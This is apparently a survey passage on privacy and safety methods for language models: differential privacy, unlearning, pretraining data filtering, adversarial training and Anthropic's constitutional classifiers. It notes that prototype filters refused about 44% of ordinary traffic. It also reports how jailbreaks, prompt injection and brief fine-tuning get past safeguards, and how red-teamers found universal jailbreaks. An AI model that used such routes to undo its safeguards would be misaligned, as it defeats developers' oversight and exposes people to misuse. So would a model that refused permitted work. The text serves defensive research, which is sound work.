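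The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. With an ε of 2, any result may be up to e², or about 7.4, times as likely with the record as without it. If a model that never saw Anna's hospital file has a one-in-a-million chance of printing her insurance number by luck, training on it can raise that chance to about 7.4 in a million, which is still harmless. The δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the bound fails, and Abadi and colleagues advise keeping it below one divided by the number of records.

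The guarantee is weaker for things an attacker could already half guess. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, often from the model's unusually low error on it. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset has HIV. When ε is 2, and ignoring δ, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 88% certain (7.4/8.4).

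### DP-SGD

The simplest approach would be to add random noise to the finished weights. But nobody can usefully bound how far one record moved them, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues, most of them at Google, instead limited each record's influence at every step of training. Their algorithm is called DP-SGD, for differentially private stochastic gradient descent:

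1. Pick a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C. This step is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the number of examples.
4. Update the weights with the result.
5. Add the privacy loss from this step to a running total.

In symbols, the noisy gradient for a batch of L examples is

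$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

where σ sets the amount of noise. If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. No example can then move the sum by more than 1, and the noise hides a movement of that size.

The paper's main theoretical advance was a tighter way to calculate the running total of privacy losses. For a model trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 1% of the data, with σ at 4 and δ at 10⁻⁵, the best earlier method gave an upper bound on ε of 9.34, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of up to about 11,000. The new method lowered the bound to 1.26, a factor of about 3.5, for the same training run.

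DP-SGD also has practical drawbacks. It needs a separate gradient for each example, while ordinary training software computes one for the whole batch. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, identifies computing these separate gradients as the slowest part of the procedure. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases. One likely reason is that data from people in small groups produces unusual, and therefore long, gradients, which clipping shortens most.

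### Canaries, PATE and federated learning

A guarantee covers the worst case, so researchers also wanted to measure what a given model had memorised. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted a "canary" in the training data, such as the sentence "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. After training, they ranked every possible nine-digit number by how likely the model found it. Their score, called exposure, is

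$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible canaries}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the planted one})$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a planted number that ranks first has an exposure of about 30, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1. Carlini and colleagues found that models trained in the ordinary way could memorise such secrets. DP-SGD prevented this even when ε was too large to give a useful guarantee, which suggests that the formal bound often overstates the leakage.

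AI benchmark creators now put canary strings in their files so that developers can exclude the files from training data and check whether a model was trained on them. The technique is the same as in privacy research, but the purpose is to keep test scores valid rather than to protect privacy. It is unclear whether benchmark creators took more than the name from that research.

Alignment work has dropped two other privacy tools of the period, PATE and federated learning. PATE, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, splits private data among many "teacher" models, has them vote on labels for public data, and adds noise to the vote counts. A "student" model then learns from the noisy votes, so a record that reached only one teacher can change very little. Federated learning, which Brendan McMahan's group at Google introduced the same year, has each phone compute an update to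 a shared model and send only that update to a server for averaging. The updates can still reveal something about the data, so developers often add clipping and noise. Neither tool suits the pretraining of a frontier model, because PATE needs labels to vote on and the lab doesn't need federated learning when it already holds the text on its own servers.

### Memorisation in language models

In 2021 another group led by Carlini recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training text from GPT-2, including people's names and contact details. Follow-up work found that larger models memorise more, and that text is more likely to be memorised if it appears many times in the training data. By 2026 there was evidence that models had memorised whole chapters. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) cites a finding that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books so thoroughly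 that long parts were easy to extract.

A record is harder to define in web text than in a hospital dataset, where one row is one patient. A phone number may appear on fifty web pages, so a method that hides the effect of any one page does not hide the number. Some memorisation is also desirable, because users want a model to know the capital of Poland and the wording of a software licence.

The labs mostly responded with practical measures that carry no guarantee, such as removing duplicates and personal details from the training text and training models not to recite it. These measures can help a good deal. Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) shows that memorisation fell from one generation of Gemma models to the next because of changes in design and training, without differential privacy.

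### What VaultGemma's guarantee costs

VaultGemma is a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the first step of pretraining. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. When Google released it in 2025, it was the largest open model trained this way.

The noise in DP-SGD is added once per batch, so a bigger batch dilutes it. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, for 100,000 steps. That comes to some 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. The scores were still far below those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and close to those of a GPT-2 model from 2019:

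| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The largest gap is in factual knowledge, as expected from a method that limits how much a model can learn from any one text. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether VaultGemma leaves out the facts it failed to learn. They had several models write encyclopedia articles, then used another model to split each article into single claims and check them against the real Wikipedia page. On science topics, the page supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the pages were newer than its training data. VaultGemma therefore filled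 the gaps in its knowledge with false statements. A larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same data mixture scored 50.3%, so the choice of data doesn't explain the difference.

Ramesh and colleagues also taught invented facts to a small GPT-2 model. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. These thresholds probably don't transfer to other models. VaultGemma has a stricter privacy budget but still learned some facts, presumably because it was trained with very large batches.

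In return, the model showed no memorisation when Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether its next 50 matched the original, exactly or nearly. Every other Gemma model reproduced some passages.

The guarantee of ε = 2 covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document spans several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For seven sequences together, ε grows to 14, which allows them to change the probability of a given training outcome by a factor of up to about 1.2 million (e¹⁴). The formal guarantee therefore gives such a document almost no protection, although the memorisation test suggests that the actual protection is much better.

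Larger models face an additional problem. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, compare the size of the noise with the size of the clipped gradient in a layer with n₁ inputs and n₂ outputs:

$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} \propto \frac{\sigma}{B}\left(\sqrt{n_1} + \sqrt{n_2}\right)$$

where B is the batch size. Making the layer 100 times wider in both directions makes the noise ten times larger relative to the signal, and the developer has to compensate with a larger batch or accept slower learning. Wang and colleagues point out that training can still work when the noise is larger than the signal, and they show how to carry settings over from small models to larger ones. But their language experiments used GPT-2.

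As of December 2026, no developer appears to have announced a frontier model pretrained with differential privacy. The closest equivalent is private fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has fine-tuned models with several billion weights this way, on thousands of machines. This protects the fine-tuning data, which may well be the most sensitive data, but not anything the model memorised earlier. Filtering and deduplication have replaced DP-SGD for pretraining, and alignment researchers have had little use for it.

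### Machine unlearning as a response to deletion requests

Differential privacy has to be in place before training starts, while machine unlearning lets a developer remove something a model has already learned. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015, and the need for unlearning soon became more urgent when European law gave people a right to have their data erased. Deleting a row from a database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The developer could retrain the model without that row, but doing so for every request would be impractical.

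Cao and Yang rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends on the data only through sums. A simple spam filter, for instance, counts how often each word occurs in spam and in other mail. To remove a message's influence, the developer subtracts its words from the counts, which leaves exactly the filter that would have existed without that message.

Neural networks have no such counts. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues divided the training data into shards, trained a separate model on each, and combined the models' predictions by vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards of equal size, that means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data, and on less if saved checkpoints allow a restart from just before the record first appeared. However, each model learns from less data. Influence functions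 offered an approximate alternative that required less computation.

In each case, success was clearly defined as producing a model that was the same, or nearly the same, as one that had never seen the data.

### WMDP and the removal of hazardous knowledge

When a company wants its model to forget how to help with a biological attack, nobody can list the records to delete. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) was an attempt to measure and remove this kind of knowledge, led by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Li, Pan and colleagues cite Cao and Yang as the origin of unlearning and note that most later methods erased particular samples or facts, whereas they wanted to erase a whole domain of knowledge.

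WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to write. The first version had 4,157 questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a version with about 3,670, more than half of them on cybersecurity. Experts wrote questions about neighbouring or preliminary knowledge and removed anything sensitive, because publishing dangerous questions would defeat the purpose. They kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions as a private check. Models did about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is good evidence that the proxy works.

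Their unlearning method, which the first version of the paper calls CUT and later versions call RMU, fine-tunes the model on two sets of text. The "forget" set contains papers and code on hazardous subjects, and the "retain" set contains ordinary Wikipedia text. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_f) - (M_{\text{old}}(x_f) + c\,v)\rVert^2}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_r) - M_{\text{old}}(x_r)\rVert^2}_{\text{retain}}$$

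M is the activation at one layer, x_f a hazardous text, x_r an ordinary one, and c and α set the strength of each part. The steering vector v is the activation for "You are a novice at" some subject minus the activation for "You are an expert at" the same subject. If the old activation on a hazardous text is (1, 2), v is (−1, 0) and c is 3, training moves the activation towards (−2, 2), while activations on ordinary text stay where they were. RMU, the later version, replaces the novice direction with a random one, so it scrambles the activation instead of making it resemble a beginner's.

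| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 25%, so most of the measurable knowledge seemed to be gone. Linear probes on the activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that broke the original Yi model in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the edited one after 2,500, though the attack used just one question from each field. The method also removed too much knowledge, and scores fell sharply on ordinary virology and computer security, which doctors and defenders need.

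Unlearning counts as adapted. Its purpose changed from honouring deletion requests to preventing misuse, and its procedure has little in common with the earlier subtraction and sharding methods. The design of the test carried over, and a method must still remove one body of data from a finished model while leaving the rest intact.

### The knowledge comes back

Fine-tuning is a harder test than linear probes or clever prompts, and anyone who has a model's weights can do it. In 2024 Jakub Łucki and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge in models edited with RMU. Those examples could not have taught the models virology, so the knowledge must still have been there.

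Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger turned this reasoning into a general test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They had models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning, which should not have been possible if unlearning had removed the facts.

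*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier evidence that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo such safeguards. It quotes an earlier explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a capability and leaves the capability itself unchanged. A wrapper may still be useful to a company that keeps its weights private and controls fine-tuning, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

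### Filtering the pretraining data

The alternative is to leave material on the dangerous subject out of the training data. This returns to the original standard for unlearning, a model that never saw the data. Retraining a model for each deletion request took too much computation, but a developer who wants to exclude a whole subject needs to do it only once.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter for the training data had two stages. The first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which had about 6,000 entries according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of the project. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. A small language model then judged the rest, though a stricter version of the filter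 discarded them without this second check. Even the most demanding version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers also had to fix the WMDP test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they gave the model each option separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

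| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, with the second stage for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the second test, the filtered models scored at chance. More importantly, they resisted relearning the filtered material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

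O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, since someone who can run 100 can usually run more. They expect finding good data to be harder than running more steps. Filtered models could also answer questions when the relevant passage was in the prompt, so filtering is less useful for a model that can search the web. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text helped with this problem, but no combination resisted both fine-tuning and a prompt that contained the answer.

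Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment is weak evidence either way about how filtering would affect a frontier model.

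Results on scale are more encouraging. Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text as poorly as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both effects grew with model size, and token filtering held up against fine-tuning ten times better than a leading unlearning method. Token filtering also did not make it harder to train the models to refuse medical questions, which had been a worry.

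In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) combined the two approaches. They filtered medical text out of the main training data and, between ordinary training steps, adjusted the model's weights to make its predictions of such text worse. A 1-billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The weight adjustment is an old unlearning technique, which may therefore work much better during pretraining than afterwards.

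Most frontier labs already do some basic filtering of training data for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had said precisely what it removed or how it checked the result, so it is hard to judge how well the labs' filters work.

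Filtering is on its way to replacing unlearning as a defence against misuse, but its value for alignment in the narrower sense is less certain. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or sabotage their work, so that a model doesn't learn these strategies. But O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, and not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Deception seems to involve both knowledge and behavioural tendencies.

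### Studying conversations without reading them

Labs also need to know how people use their models, but the conversations are often private. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system of the same name for studying this use. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users, and a model scores the remaining descriptions from 1 to 5 for private information. Staff see only descriptions such as "help with job applications". In 2025, Anthropic used a similar pipeline for alignment work, studying which values Claude expresses in real conversations.

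None of these steps comes with a mathematical guarantee. According to the Clio paper, personal details might slip through several stages if the stages fail in the same way, which is plausible when language models do most of the work. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from Clio's output. OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT also relied on informal protections. Software removed personal details, and models classified the messages so that no researcher had to read them.

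Google researchers showed in 2025 that a formal privacy guarantee is possible. Their system, Urania, groups conversations with a differentially private algorithm and picks keywords for each group from noisy counts. A language model then writes the description from the keywords alone. Further processing of differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee, so it covers the description too.

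Differential privacy suits this task much better than it suits pretraining. If each user contributes one conversation and ε is 1, a count needs noise of only about 1, which is negligible for a group of 5,000. But that noise would hide a group of one, and a safety team looking for a new kind of misuse may be most interested in the first person to try it. Clio's minimum group size also hides such cases, but Anthropic can lower it when investigating abuse. Lowering the threshold in Urania would use up more of the privacy budget.

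## Robustness methods: from image perturbations to jailbreak defence, 2017 to 2026

Filtering the training data removes some dangerous knowledge, but frontier models still contain much that their developers do not want to give to everyone. Developers therefore train them to refuse certain requests, and some users try to get around the refusals. Robustness researchers had long studied a simpler contest, in which one side alters an image and the other tries to keep a classifier's label correct. Frontier labs in 2026 use versions of these researchers' training method and standard for testing defences, but not their mathematical guarantees.

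### Adversarial training and its cost

Tiny changes can fool an image classifier because they add up. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing every number by 3% of its range, in whichever direction raises the total, adds about 0.92. That may be enough to change the label, although the picture looks the same to a person.

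Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a problem with two opposing parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner part looks for the allowed change that does the most damage to each picture, and the outer part looks for weights that keep even this damage small on average. Adversarial training alternates between the two:

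1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Start each one at a random point within the limit. Nudge its pixels several times in the direction that raises the loss, bringing it back whenever it leaves the limit.
3. Compute the gradient for the weights, using the altered pictures and their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and take the next batch.

The main experiments used images of digits and CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR10, each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Training altered each picture in seven steps before each update, so an update took roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

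The method also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. An ordinary network labelled 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR10 test pictures correctly, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained one. Under the strongest attack in the paper, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8%. Accuracy was higher on the digits, at 98.8% on unaltered pictures and 89.3% under attack. Small networks sometimes learned only to give every picture the same label.

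Robustness also depended on the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues allowed large changes to the images but trained against a weak, one-step attack, the network learned to handle the narrow range of examples that attack produced and had no resistance to stronger attacks.

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable in robust classifiers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict in a fairly simple setting. It attributes the conflict to robust classifiers learning different features from ordinary ones, and finds that the robust features tend to match human perception better.

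### Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

Adversarial training comes without a proof, because a tester who finds no damaging change may have searched badly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a proof for any classifier that copes well with random noise. To label a picture, the software makes many copies, adds different noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, then no change smaller than R can alter the result:

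$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

The standard deviation of the noise is σ, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, giving 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ at 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 covers changes to 100 pixel values of about 16 out of 255 each.

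The proof considers the worst classifier that would give these probabilities. If the picture moves by a distance d, the winning label's probability can fall no lower than

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\bigr)$$

where Φ turns the position back into a probability. At d = 0.64 this is Φ(1.28 − 1.28), or one half. Beyond that distance the other label could win.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures, using a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, the certified share fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%, because a larger radius needs more noise, which hides more of the picture. The software can only estimate the two probabilities from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. An earlier proof for the same technique used inequalities from differential privacy, which sets a similar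 kind of limit.

### Defences that failed once the tester adapted

Certificates were attractive partly because so many other defences had failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences without certificates accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples, so the usual search failed even though such examples still existed. Using attacks designed for each defence, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

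One defence encoded pixel values in coarse steps and was combined with adversarial training. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 was 80%, but the new test reduced this to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone. The method of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on hiding the gradient, and the test did not overturn its reported robustness.

Athalye and colleagues concluded that researchers must evaluate a defence with an adaptive attack. The tester designs this attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works, and obeys only the limits the defenders have stated. If the defenders then change anything, the tester starts again. They also recommend running several attacks and counting an input as safe only if all of them fail.

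Researchers accepted this advice before they learned to follow it well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences, even though their developers had tried to run adaptive tests. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so testers could not simply automate the work.

Few people expected criminals to alter pictures by 8 parts in 255. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives another reason to study robustness, which is to measure progress that ordinary accuracy misses. A classifier may beat people on normal pictures and still do no better than chance on pictures that people find easy. This resembles the 2016 safety agenda's concern with accidental failures.

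### Language models and the loss of the radius

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) distinguishes two main aims of attacks on language models. A jailbreak is meant to make the model act against its developer's wishes. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user's wishes. Prompt injection became more serious as companies gave models the ability to send messages, change files and run programs.

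Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that both problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old one. The link between the two periods is well documented, since two of the paper's four authors, Nicholas Carlini (now at Anthropic) and Florian Tramèr, had worked on the tests of image defences.

A robustness certificate requires a set of inputs that should all get the same answer. For images, a small distance from the original defines this set reasonably well. Text has no equivalent, since adding "not" to a dosage instruction changes one word but reverses the meaning, while two messages can make the same request with almost no words in common.

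The desired property has changed as well. A certificate guarantees that the label of one picture stays the same under small changes to that picture. A lab wants its model never to give certain answers, whatever the prompt, so stability near one prompt is of little use. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that this judge may be wrong or open to attack itself. It can also make a defence look better than it is if the defence uses a similar model as its filter.

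The paper lists the main defences for language models as training on known attacks, training against altered activations, separate classifiers, and random changes to the prompt. Random prompt changes resemble smoothing, but according to the paper, none of these defences allows formal analysis of a system's security. For frontier language models, certified robustness is classed as "dropped".

Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the radius was always an artificial limit, and that researchers are now working on the real problem. This seems right, but it also means that they have lost a clear measure of success. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid a certain kind of output rather than get every label right. Rando and colleagues answer that the same dangerous information can take many forms, some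 of which look innocent. They recommend studying smaller, well-defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding.

### Training on failures and on altered activations

Adversarial training adapted to text more easily, because it requires only inputs on which the model fails. In red teaming, people or other language models try to make a model misbehave, and developers can then add the successful attempts to the training data, paired with preferred replies. As in 2017, a model may learn to resist only the attacks it was trained on. Gradient search found better attacks on image models than people did, but according to Rando and colleagues, human experts still do better than automatic search against language models, partly because words are discrete and software cannot change them by a small amount.

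Activations are continuous, so researchers moved the search inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits a model into a first part f, which turns the prompt x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into a reply. The software alters the activations between the two parts and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the objective as

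$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < 6}\; L\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\bigr) - L\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\bigr)$$

where y is a harmless reply and ỹ a harmful one. The loss L is lower for a reply that the model finds more likely. The change δ therefore tries to make the harmful reply likelier and the harmless one less likely, while training adjusts the weights to do the opposite.

Suppose the model gives the harmless reply a probability of 0.8 and the harmful one 0.01. The objective is L for the harmless reply minus L for the harmful one, where L is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so it equals 0.22 − 4.61, or about −4.4. If a change to the activations brings both probabilities to 0.3, the objective rises to 0, and the next update is meant to lower it again. In the 2026 paper, the software takes 16 steps to find each change, applies changes at four depths in the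 model, and trains for 500 steps in all.

The limit of 6 restores the mathematical form of the 2017 objective but has no comparably clear meaning. A person can see that a picture of a cat still looks like a cat after a change of 8 parts in 255. Nobody can say which prompts correspond to a distance of 6 between activations, and some altered activations may match no possible prompt. The 2024 paper chose its limits by trying several values. To reduce side effects, it also mixed in training on harmless tasks or penalised changes in the model's replies to harmless prompts.

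Frontier labs disclose little about their methods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* credits "new training techniques for model robustness" for GPT-6 Astra's improvement on the company's cyber jailbreak tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra more robust over long tasks. These descriptions don't show whether OpenAI used anything like the min-max objective.

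Adversarial training carried over in adapted form. Developers still train models on inputs or activations chosen to make them fail, but they now aim to prevent harmful behaviour rather than misclassification.

### Constitutional classifiers

A lab can also leave the model alone and train a separate filter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

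1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies of both kinds.
3. Software varies these examples by translating and rephrasing them, and a model generates jailbreak attempts to add to them.
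4. The developers fine-tune language models on the results, together with a large set of ordinary harmless text. One becomes a filter for inputs and another a filter for outputs.

The output filter estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the constitution and generate new data. Step 3 applies adversarial training to a classifier, as researchers did in 2017.

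Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model protected by prototype filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, an approach that works on nearly all questions in a field. The task was to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. The best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, so the scores may understate the filters' strength.

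The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, whereas the model alone blocked 14%. This is weaker evidence than the human test, because nobody adapted those attempts to the new filters.

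In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants attacked Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which withstood the attacks for five days. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, four people then passed all eight levels, one of them with a true universal jailbreak. Anthropic kept the approach, and in May 2025 its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards for attacks on the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4.

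### Cheaper classifiers with fewer false refusals

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the old output filter, which checked only the reply, with an "exchange classifier" that checks the request and reply together. Some replies look harmless until one reads the request. The new classifier used more compute, so they added a smaller one that checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, a linear probe on the model's own activations does this first check.

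The table shows how each system performed against human testers. A serious weakness is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Computation relative to the old filters | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
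| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the old filters added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in 2025, the final version would add roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic in their own comparison, so most of the drop does not come from the new design.

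The three newer systems had too few weaknesses to rank them by count. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Combined, the newer systems had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence that reading the request and reply together helps, although the testing rules changed somewhat between systems. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

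Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final version in some 1,700 hours. For suspicious exchanges, it averages the scores of the probe and the classifier, and the researchers found that these two make more independent mistakes than two classifiers do. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues warned that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its best member. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues instead that several unrelated signals are harder to evade than a better version of one. Anthropic's results favour combination, but the direct comparison used a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how a new attacker would fare.

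Low refusal rates may also depend on a narrow subject. Claude Fable 5 has filters for cybersecurity and biology, and when they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch, so a switch could have happened in almost 5%. A session contains many exchanges, so this figure is not directly comparable with 0.05%. The article adds that the filters appear quite sensitive.

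Anthropic widened the safety margin of its cyber filters for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the release, nevertheless says false alarms were less of a problem than when Fable 5 came out.

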